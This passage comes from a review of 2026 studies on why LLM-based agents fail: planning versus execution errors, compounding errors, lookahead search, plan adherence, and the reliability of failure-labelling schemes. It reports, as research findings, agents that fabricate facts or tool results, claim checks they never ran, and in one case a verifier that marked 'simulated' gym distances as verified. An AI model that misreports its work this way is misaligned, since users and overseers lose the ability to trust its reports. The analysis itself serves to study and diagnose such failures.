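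Accuracy stayed close to perfect over many turns when the models only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. It declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models had difficulty keeping track of the total while doing something else. In an agent, the harness could do this particular job by storing the total in ordinary code.

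About a tenth of replies broke the required format, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Qwen3-8B did worse because it often wrote out the whole sum instead of just the result.

### How earlier errors cause later ones

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so a constant small risk at each step can't explain the failures. One possible cause is that the context gets longer. Another is that wrong answers already in the context make further ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, the likely continuation may be another wrong answer.

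One experiment separated the effect of a run's length from the effect of the model's earlier errors by measuring accuracy at turn 100 after the model's previous answers had been rewritten. In one version every earlier answer was correct, so any decline since the first turn had to come from length. In the others, a chosen share of the answers was wrong, but the format stayed the same. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

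Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The test software also removed the model's reasoning from the history after each turn, so the model reasoned afresh each turn.

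Removing old reasoning greatly hurt performance on ARC-AGI-3, where the model then had to work out the rules of the game again on every turn. In the running-total task, the words and the dictionary remain in the context, so the model loses nothing it needs. A harness should therefore keep old reasoning if it contains something the model can't easily recover.

Other remedies were less reliable. Gemma3 models told to think step by step still made more errors after seeing errors. When the researchers told models to recheck their total on every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but filled its context sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Voting among several answers helped only slightly. Dropping all but the latest turns from the context worked much better for Gemma3 12B, but this is safe only when the latest total contains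 everything that matters from earlier turns.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that some resembled self-conditioning. The share was about 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text) and 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop). They searched for labels such as "inefficient plan" and "progress misjudge", which describe decision failures. Earlier errors in the context may therefore harm an agent's choices as well as its execution.

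### The effect of reasoning before answering

In another test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the larger models they tried, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of that model, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

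In principle, a model could learn to add a list in parallel rather than step by step. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but could handle much longer chains with it.

These results date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so the step counts are a poor guide to current systems. The 2026 experiments below use different tasks and don't update the counts, but anyone can repeat the original test because a program generates the examples. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because a real agent has many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

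### Web tasks with a human plan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, supplied plans for more realistic work. They used 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, such as finding the GameStop shop nearest to a given zip code and setting it as the user's home store.

Their agent has a planner, which lists subgoals, and an executor, which turns each subgoal into actions such as clicking and typing. A separate model call then checks whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run must pass through. To isolate the executor, the researchers had GPT-5 nano turn these points into short written plans, corrected the plans by hand, and used them in place of the planner's output.

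With GPT-5 nano as the executor, the agent completed all the subgoals in 38.5% of plans and succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. The task success rate was 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are small, inexpensive models, so larger ones might do considerably better.

The comparison with the agent's own plans also points to execution as the main obstacle. When GPT-5 nano wrote plans in PDDL, a formal language for stating what must be true before and after each step, the executor did only slightly worse than with the human plans. It did worse still with plans in ordinary prose. The prose plans averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 4.4 in PDDL and 3.0 in the human plans, and about 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan, compared with 15% of the PDDL steps.

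Aghzal and colleagues also measured how the executors went wrong. The table gives percentages.

| Error | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions that changed nothing on the page | 34.2 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| Actions outside the required website | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Direct links that led to no real page | 32.0 | 25.3 | 31.2 |
| Failures in which the agent kept repeating an action | 10.4 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

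When GPT-5 nano had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. With the list, the model could not invent buttons, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

Many of these errors involve decisions, even though the researchers count them as execution. In one run, which used the model's own PDDL plan, the agent had to find ticket deals for Great Escape, a theme park owned by Six Flags. It searched Google and opened a page for a different park, Great Adventure. This was a decision failure, because the agent was looking for the right park but chose the wrong page. It later found a menu of parks but failed three times to select Great Escape. That could have been a harness failure if the tool couldn't operate the menu.

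The human plan for the same task had only two steps: go to the park's page, then go to its ticket store. On average, the executor took more than two actions for each human subgoal, and it had to choose those actions itself. When the model's plans split a human subgoal into smaller steps, roughly 70% of the splits let the executor achieve a subgoal that it had been unable to achieve before. Splitting an already compact subgoal could make results worse. Still, a more detailed plan would have prevented some of the failures that Aghzal and colleagues attribute to execution.

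The replanning results support the same conclusion. After a failed attempt, GPT-5 nano wrote a new plan using information it had gathered from the website, and its success rate rose substantially. The new plans were less like the human plans than the original plans were, but they suited the websites better. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

A model also did the scoring. When the researchers checked 50 of its final verdicts by hand, they agreed with 43. The success rates could be off by several points, but such errors are unlikely to make an executor that nearly always succeeds look like one that often fails.

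### Planning when every move works

The opposite experiment needs a setting in which the agent's actions can't go wrong. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two items, such as a film and its director. The agent starts at one item and follows links to reach the answer. A given link always leads to the same item, and the part of the graph supplied with each question always contains a route to the answer. The agent can therefore fail only by choosing a wrong link or stopping at the wrong point.

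The researchers kept the model and the scoring signal the same and changed how the agent chose its moves. A single-step agent takes the link that looks best now. Beam search keeps several promising routes open but ranks them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulates a few moves beyond each option and chooses according to where they lead.

They also built a stronger form of lookahead called FLARE. It simulates many routes, usually three moves deep, and a language model compares the routes and scores them. FLARE then passes each score back to the moves that led there. To decide which move a from state s to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

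Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Here Q is the move's average score so far, N(s) is the number of times FLARE has visited the state, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c controls how much it explores. The second term favours rarely tried moves. After the simulations, the agent makes only the best first move, then plans again from the new position.

The researchers tested for short-sighted choices by building traps, moves with high immediate scores that lead away from a good answer. The table shows how often each agent took a trap on its first move, when on average it made its first error, and how often it recovered from that error.

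| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap on first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered from first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Single-step and beam-search agents usually made their first error within the first few moves, and they rarely reached the answer after an early error. Lookahead agents recovered more consistently wherever the first error occurred, but they still failed to recover in more than three-quarters of cases overall.

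The researchers then forced the agents' first move. When they imposed a correct one, the methods performed about equally well, which is good evidence that the methods had differed mainly because some of them chose a better first move. When they imposed a trap, every method failed, though this partly reflects how they built the traps.

FLARE also raised accuracy across four models and two existing agent frameworks. On CWQ, a set of complex questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with single-step choices to 71.8% with FLARE, and it rose by more than 11 points on each of two other sets. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o with single-step choices in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth.

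Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that single-step choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose move A looks better than move B, but A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of M one move later. A single-step agent always takes A and gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search also fails if enough worthless moves outrank B. Looking one move further ahead is enough to find the reward. The proof shows that such situations can exist, but not how common they are in real work.

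The paper concludes that reasoning is different from planning. This conclusion depends on treating a model's reasoning as a series of choices about the best next step, but a model can also think through the consequences of a move before it acts. The models in the main experiments also date from 2024, before most developers trained their models to reason at length. The paper's results on ALFWorld give another reason to doubt the conclusion. A ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% with no explicit search.

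Lookahead also gives the agent information. A single-step agent may take a wrong link because it sees only the immediate scores and not what lies beyond the link, so some of its errors are guesses made with too little information, not decision failures in the strict sense. Simulation is easy in a graph, where trying a route takes only computing time. An agent that sends refunds would need a good model of the payment system, because it can't send the money to see what happens.

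### Do agents follow their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked the same agent to choose one of four planning modes, write a plan and carry it out.

- In predefined mode, the agent writes the whole plan in advance and doesn't revise it.
- In sequential mode, it carries out one step at a time and updates the rest of the plan as it learns more.
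- In hierarchical mode, a coordinator divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- In search mode, the agent drafts several plans and carries out each one separately, and a model then picks the most promising run.

In the main comparison, the researchers either put the plan in the context of an ordinary ReAct loop, which did not require the model to follow it, or gave it to an executor built for the chosen mode. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two web benchmarks, Mind2Web and WebArena, and ran each configuration three times.

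When the plan was only in the context, the agents often departed from it. Depending on the model, they completed every step in the declared order in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% to 68% on WebArena. On ALFWorld, they did so in 37% to 50% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, but in only 5% to 21% when it had six or seven.

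Some of that decline is inevitable, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If the chance of keeping to each step were constant, DeepSeek's 37% on the shorter plans would imply about 23% on the longer ones, close to the measured 21%. By the same calculation, Qwen3.6 should have kept to about 23% of the longer plans and Gemma 4 to about 36%. They kept to only 10% and 5%, so their chance of keeping to each step was also lower on the longer plans.

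An agent can depart from its plan without failing at execution, for example by skipping the remaining cupboards once it finds the object it needs in the first. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek followed its plan in 27% of runs but succeeded in 48%, so it succeeded without following the plan in at least a fifth of runs. Judging whether an agent followed its plan is also hard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic check scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human annotators, who scored only 0.35 against each other.

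The matching executor, built for the mode the model chose, usually improved results. The table gives success rates in percent, first with the plan in the context and then with the matching executor.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 48.0 / 72.1 | 54.0 / 66.7 | 15.3 / 56.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0 / 41.5 | 22.3 / 31.3 | 12.6 / 25.7 |
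| WebArena | 47.2 / 46.0 | 33.8 / 40.4 | 30.4 / 43.2 |
| Mind2Web | 3.8 / 5.1 | 3.6 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 11.3 |

Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on ALFWorld. For that comparison, they used search mode on every task after the results had shown it was the best of the four modes, and search mode gets several attempts at each task. To allow for the extra attempts, they also ran the ReAct agent three times and had the same judge pick the best run. Search mode was still ahead by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points on WebArena.

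Following the plan more strictly accounts for only part of the improvement. The predefined executor follows its plan without revising it. On ALFWorld, it raised Gemma 4's success rate from 15% to 52%, but DeepSeek's only from 48% to 56% and Qwen3.6's from 54% to 55%. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's from 47% to 37%. The hierarchical executor raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld to 84%, but it also divides the work among several workers, so its advantage can't be attributed to faithful execution alone. The experiment is better evidence for the value of a harness that structures the work, especially on longer tasks, where the advantage over the plain loop was usually largest.

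The models were poor at choosing a mode for a particular task. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks left the expected success rate about the same. A judge's ratings of the plans also predicted success poorly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.18 on ALFWorld. A plan can look sound but suit the environment badly, and this is hard to detect without carrying out the plan.

The four studies draw the line between planning and execution in different places, so we can't compare their failure rates directly.

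| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | A complete plan and all the knowledge needed | Number of steps, model size, errors in the history, reasoning | Execution alone fails over many steps; earlier errors cause more, except in models trained to reason |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Human subgoals, in the test of the executor | Model, source of the plan, action format, replanning | At best 38.5% of plans completed and 36.4% of tasks successful; many of the errors involve small decisions |
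| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Moves that always work and a guaranteed route to the answer | Method of choosing the next move | Early short-sighted choices are hard to recover from; lookahead makes them rarer |
| Oota and colleagues | Model, tools and limits on steps | Planning mode and type of executor | Agents often depart from their plans; matching executors usually help, partly by restructuring the work |

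## Sorting failed runs into decision and execution failures

Researchers can collect failed runs from ordinary benchmarks, read the trajectories and label each failure. This covers far more runs than a designed experiment, and a harness designer should be able to use the counts to decide whether to help the agent choose better or to help it carry out its choices. But researchers disagree about which mistakes count as bad decisions, so their counts can differ widely even for similar runs.

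*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into two levels. The decision level covers output that the harness can't parse, calls to nonexistent tools, calls with invalid parameters, and "reasoning deficits", which are valid actions that don't serve the goal. The execution level covers runs that hit the step limit, overflow the context window or run out of time.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort failures into ten types in three groups. The reasoning group includes disobeying an instruction and overlooking information in the context. The control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing after the task is finished, and looping. The action group covers actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning, incorrect tool calls, and calls that return an error. They built AgentScope, a diagnostic tool, around these types.

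*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into seven types: problems with the environment, problems with the instructions, planning errors, false assumptions, memory limits, forgotten constraints and accumulated errors. It has no separate type for execution failures. The paper's benchmark, HORIZON, contains tasks of several lengths, which should show how failures change as tasks get longer.

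### One malformed call under three schemes

For an example of an execution failure, suppose the shop's agent correctly concludes that it owes the customer £18 for the mug. The refund tool takes a whole number of pence, but the agent sends the text "£18.00". The tool rejects the call, the agent never tries again, and the customer gets nothing.

In UniACE, the rejected call is a tool invocation error, which is a decision-level failure. Bi and colleagues would call it an invocation issue, which is an action failure. In HORIZON it is a planning error, because Wang, Bai and colleagues define planning to include wrong concrete actions taken under an appropriate plan, and they list syntax and type errors among them. That label is uncertain, though, because the first question on the checklist they used for the short example runs in their paper is whether the action had no effect. Read literally,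 the checklist would put the rejected call under environment.

If the agent instead sends a valid call for 18 pence, UniACE classifies the mistake as a reasoning deficit, because the call is formally valid but doesn't achieve the goal. This is still a decision-level failure. No single mistake by the model can be an execution failure in UniACE, because its execution level only records which limit the run exceeded. Bi and colleagues use "execution failure" in yet another sense, for cases where a tool reports an error, even if the agent called it correctly.

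Applying each paper's definitions to five events gives these labels.

| Event | UniACE | AgentScope | HORIZON | Decision or execution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed call in a sound plan | Tool invocation error (decision) | Invocation issue (action) | Planning error | Execution failure |
| Agent gives up with the answer in reach | Reasoning deficit (decision) | Premature termination (control flow) | Planning error | Decision failure |
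| Agent overlooks an instruction still in its context | Reasoning deficit (decision) | Context miss or instruction unfollowing (reasoning) | Catastrophic forgetting | Decision failure |
| Harness drops an instruction from a full context | Context overflow (execution) | Insufficient context (reasoning) | Memory limitation | Harness failure |
| Website blocks the only page with the answer | No type of its own | Execution failure (action) | Environment error | Neither, because the agent lacks the information |

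### Failure shares in UniACE

Zhu and colleagues ran 15 models in the same harness on seven benchmarks, which cover areas such as customer service, databases and web search. They analysed the failures of four models in detail. They used a language model to assign each failed run one or more failure types, based on the run's trajectory, any error message and the scorer's reasoning.

Reasoning deficits were the most common type of failure for three of the four models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common was output that the harness couldn't parse, at 37.8% of labels, followed by reasoning deficits at 31.8%. Hitting the step limit accounted for 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's labels and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Timeouts and context overflow were each below 5% for every model.

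The next table shows how much the share of decision failures depends on whether format and tool-call errors are counted as decision or execution failures. The right-hand column gives minimums because each total omits one type of decision-level failure that Zhu and colleagues don't report separately for that model.

| Model | Reasoning deficits only | Adding format or tool-call errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
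| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.1% | at least 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.2% | at least 62.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.6% | at least 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | at least 69.6% |

Whether DeepSeek or GPT-5-mini has the larger share of decision failures depends on how we define them, even for the same runs. By UniACE's definition, DeepSeek's share is larger than GPT-5-mini's, which is at most 67.6% after we subtract the runs that hit the step limit. If we count only reasoning deficits, DeepSeek's share is much smaller than GPT-5-mini's.

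These are also shares of labels, not of failed runs. If 100 failed runs all had reasoning deficits and 50 of them also hit the step limit, there would be 150 labels. Reasoning deficits would make up 67% of the labels and the step limit 33%, even though they affected 100% and 50% of the runs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the step-limit failures to weak termination on long tasks, but they allowed each agent only 20 steps. On web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek averaged 19.9 steps and succeeded 4% of the time, so it was usually still working when the harness stopped it. Some of those runs were probably hopeless and others might have succeeded with more steps, but Zhu and colleagues label both as step-limit failures.

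### When the harness or the website causes the failure

Some of UniACE's "decision" failures depend on the harness. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 36.7% in the benchmark's original harness and 63.3% in UniACE. The original harness required the model to write its actions as text in a set format, whereas UniACE accepts structured tool calls. The trajectories suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures. Zhu and colleagues' scheme would class those as decision failures, even though changing the interface removed many of them.

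Other scores fell, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, which went from 81.1% to 45.6% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On an earlier version of those tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, reversing their order. After reading trajectories, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier output delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. The comparison relies on published scores for the original harnesses, so something besides the harness may have changed. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's failure shares as a fixed property of the model, since GPT-4o's mix of failures might look quite different in its original harness.

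A harness can contribute to what looks like a decision failure. One web-search question asks for the headmistress of the school that a football coach attended. In the original harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash made three searches, found the coach, and then answered "I do not know" with 17 steps left. The harness's instructions listed that exact answer as an option, and any plain-text reply ended the run. In UniACE, the same model with the same search tools found the headmistress in five or eight steps, depending on how the search results were presented. UniACE's prompt includes an example of a multi-stage search, and an agent can finish only by making a special call. UniACE also handles memory and errors differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

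UniACE has no type for a failure that begins outside the agent and the harness. Another question asks for the richest billionaire, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With saved copies of the relevant pages, the agent identified China and correctly answered Zhang Yiming. On the live web, it answered Zhong Shanshan, a name it took from an outdated search snippet. When the researchers removed the snippets, Forbes's site repeatedly blocked the agent. At the step limit, it answered Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate whose supporting article it could open in full. Zhu and colleagues point out that a step-limit label doesn't show whether the agent planned poorly or couldn't get to the evidence.

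Such problems may be common in web search. In all four comparisons, agents scored higher with saved pages than on the live web, by 7 to 38 points. Some of the difference probably comes from presentation rather than from website failures, because the saved pages were short extracts without menus and advertisements. The gap is still large enough that a study of live web agents needs a label for failures caused by websites.

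### Planning errors and longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues built longer tasks from short ones by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed, and had a language model label the failures. The table gives shares of the failed runs in each setting.

| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common labels |
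| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Operating-system commands | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |
| Database queries | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Simulated robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | None above 5.1% |

The planning label covers both decision and execution failures. In one database run, the user asked for several statistics about high schools in a Californian county, including enrolment and test results, but the agent wrote a single query that counted high-poverty schools. This was a decision failure, because the agent misjudged what the task required. A mistyped query under a good plan would be an execution failure, but it would get the same label. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't report how many planning errors were of each kind.

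The figure for robot arms is simpler to explain, because the model wrote its whole plan as a list of movements before the simulator carried any of them out. The model had no later turn in which to misread a result, lose track of an instruction or repeat a failed step, so almost any mistake had to be in the plan.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. They do show that success falls steeply. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length and 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. If each task at the second length had consisted of two independent tasks, each as hard as the shortest ones, success should have been about 86%, so the longer tasks seem to have been harder in some other way too.

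The paper breaks its failure labels down by setting and by model, but not by task length, so its counts don't show whether the mix of failures changed as tasks got longer. The comparison is also difficult for websites and operating-system commands because the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved in a baseline run, which leaves few failures on short tasks to compare with those on long ones.

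Some of the counts fit the conclusion poorly. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe planning errors as common in both short and long tasks, and name memory limits, forgotten constraints and accumulated errors as the typical failures of long ones. Yet accumulated errors made up only 0.1% of failures with operating-system commands and none elsewhere. The labelling may explain this. The shares add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that the judge usually gave each run one label, and it could easily have counted an early mistake that spread through a run as a planning error. The running-total experiments showed that earlier errors can cause later ones, which a single label per run would often hide.

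The two models also failed differently. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and memory limits 18.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, planning errors made up 46.5% of failures, environment problems 32.5%, misunderstood instructions 16.5% and memory limits only 2.2%.

Errors in the paper's totals make small differences unreliable. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of all failures, but only 20.8% of GPT's failures and 6.6% of Claude's. The overall share should fall between the two models' shares, but 27.5% is close to their sum. One chart's caption also names the models as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the success rates in the chart match those given elsewhere for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

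### How far to trust the labels

To test their labels, Wang, Bai and colleagues had two experts label the same 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between the two experts and 0.84 between the judge model and one human annotator, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

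If chance agreement was about one third, which is plausible when half the runs get the same label, the two experts probably agreed on about 30 of the 40 runs, even though they used the same definitions, and the judge agreed with its annotator on about 36. With only 40 runs, rough 95% intervals for chance-corrected agreement would be wide, from 0.4 to 0.8 for the experts and from 0.7 to almost 1 for the judge.

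The judge may have scored higher because it matched one expert's reading of the definitions, which the other expert didn't share, so the score doesn't show that it labels failures better than an expert does. The 40 runs are also split across four settings and seven labels, which leaves very few examples of each combination. A judge could therefore be reliable on common planning errors but poor at recognising rare types.

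In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 between their judge and human labels on whether each of 300 runs succeeded or failed. Explaining a failure is usually much harder than detecting one, and this figure provides no support for their failure types.

Bi and colleagues ran a harder test by creating failures whose type they knew. They took runs that had succeeded, introduced a failure of a chosen type, and kept the run if the task then failed and the result passed a manual check. This produced 303 runs, with the ten types in roughly equal numbers. When they gave a language model the list of types and the full record of a run, it named the right type in 18% to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. GPT-5.1 did no better than the older GPT-4o.

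AgentScope more than doubled this accuracy, to between 42% and 46% with the same two models. It first records each step's purpose, action and result in a structured form. It then asks a separate question about each type of failure, such as whether an action matches the purpose of the step before it. Finally, it selects the candidate failure that best explains the outcome. Breaking the question up helps, but AgentScope still got more than half the types wrong, even though the dataset was built around the same ten types it looks for.

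Two differences between the studies could explain why the judge used by Wang, Bai and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.84 while the one tested by Bi and colleagues was right only a fifth of the time. Bi and colleagues used more failure types, and none was common enough to be a safe guess. They also scored their judge against the failure they had introduced, whereas Wang, Bai and colleagues scored theirs against a person's opinion. A person and a model can agree because both mistake a visible symptom for the cause. But an introduced failure can set off others, so a judge that names a real later failure may be marked wrong. Neither number measures how accurate such labels are on ordinary failed runs.

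Runs with several agents are even harder to sort, because the failure may lie in how the agents coordinate. MAST, a dataset of failed multi-agent runs, labels each run with its overall types of failure. Bi and colleagues didn't use it for their tests because it doesn't mark the step at which a failure occurred or the reasons behind it. Without that information, a reader can't easily check whether a label describes the original mistake or only its consequences.

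### Disagreements about agents and about definitions

Two studies of web agents seem to disagree about why runs fail, largely because they define planning and execution errors differently. Aghzal and colleagues gave web agents human plans and concluded that execution was the main obstacle, while Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning errors caused three-quarters of failures on websites. Aghzal and colleagues counted a wrong click made while pursuing a correct subgoal as an execution failure, but the same click is a planning error in HORIZON. Both results could therefore be true of the same runs. Checking for a real disagreement would require labeling one set of runs under both schemes.

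Agreement between results can be just as misleading. UniACE reports a large share of decision failures and HORIZON a large share of planning errors, but both shares include malformed calls, and neither scheme has a label for a sound choice carried out badly. The two results therefore don't show that choices are the main problem.

Differences between models within one study are better evidence about the agents, because the definitions stay the same. Judging by the other three models in the same harness, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced unparseable output far more often than reasoning deficits would predict. With operating-system commands, memory limits accounted for 24.6% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while environment problems accounted for 44.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's. These gaps are too large to come from the definitions alone, though a judge might interpret the two models' trajectories differently.

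The claim that longer tasks bring a different mix of failures is also about agents, and more data could settle it. Researchers would need to count failures at each task length using the same labels, with enough failures on the short tasks to compare.

Specific failure types are more useful than broad groups for improving a harness. A designer who knows that 38% of DeepSeek's failure labels are for unparseable output can change the output format or have the harness return a clear error and ask again. A designer who knows only that about 70% of its failures are at the decision level might instead add a planning stage, which would not fix the formatting problem.

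## Tracing a failed run back to its first error

A harness designer needs to know when a run went wrong, as well as what type of failure occurred. A check that runs after the error may come too late, and one that targets the visible symptom may leave the cause in place.

### The symptom and the origin step

In the Alex Turner run, the symptom was the long wait for a reply, but the origin step was when the agent renamed its own account. A limit on waiting would have ended the run sooner, but the task would still have failed. Two results the agent received contained evidence that its question hadn't reached Alex, but it used neither. By the end, restoring the agent's earlier state would not have undone the damage, because the account in the company chat would still have had the wrong name.

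Wang and colleagues turned this way of reading a run into a written procedure. For each failed run, the annotator records the earliest error that led to the failure, the steps through which it spread, the symptom, any evidence against it, and what the agents did in response. Each entry must cite a specific place in the trajectory so a reader can check it.

### Where the errors began in 95 failed runs

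Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of failures on web-research and general-assistant questions that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of agents such as a web surfer and a coder, produced 29 of the 88. The other 59 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled separately for each question. The remaining seven runs came from the MAST collection. The Alex Turner run is an illustration and is not among the 95.

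In the Who&When runs, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one run 126 steps later. The table shows how the 95 runs first went wrong.

| Origin | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or tool input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
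| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

The 42% are decision failures, and so are most of the misread observations, because the agent had the right information and formed a wrong belief. Fabrication is also a decision failure when the agent invents a fact and believes it, but reporting a check it never ran is an execution failure, because the agent didn't carry out a sound plan. The scheme has no category for a sound choice carried out badly, so these counts can't show how often an execution failure came first.

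The timing of an error also isn't enough to tell whether it was a decision failure or an execution failure. More errors began while an agent was carrying out a step (34 runs) than while it was planning (24), but in 26 of those 34 runs, the error first affected the agent's plan or beliefs, not a tool call or an outside system.

The shares also depend on which systems are in the sample. Fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures, so about 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent teams. In another fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the error came before the team started work, usually because the manager passed on a garbled version of the question.

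The label for a run's symptom is a poor guide to its first error. The MAST label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of the runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a faulty handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A verifier would have had to check something different in each group.

Wang and colleagues had Claude assign all these labels, annotating each run once, and they have no figure for its agreement with human annotators. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records. As a partial check, the researchers compared the origins Claude identified with the steps that human experts had marked in Who&When. The two matched exactly in 40 of 88 runs and were within one step in 52. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin can be consistent with the experts' choice,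 because they were looking for the step that decided the outcome, and the wrong belief behind that step may have entered the plan sooner.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. In 60 of the 68 (88%), at least one agent had the evidence but no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

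An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. Four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but relied on the same belief that had caused the problem, so the agent returned to the same loop in a different form.

Wang and colleagues conclude that detection wasn't the main problem, because even the flagged errors persisted. But the sample included only failed runs. If an agent had noticed and removed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The finding that no response worked therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

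### Which controls might have caught the errors

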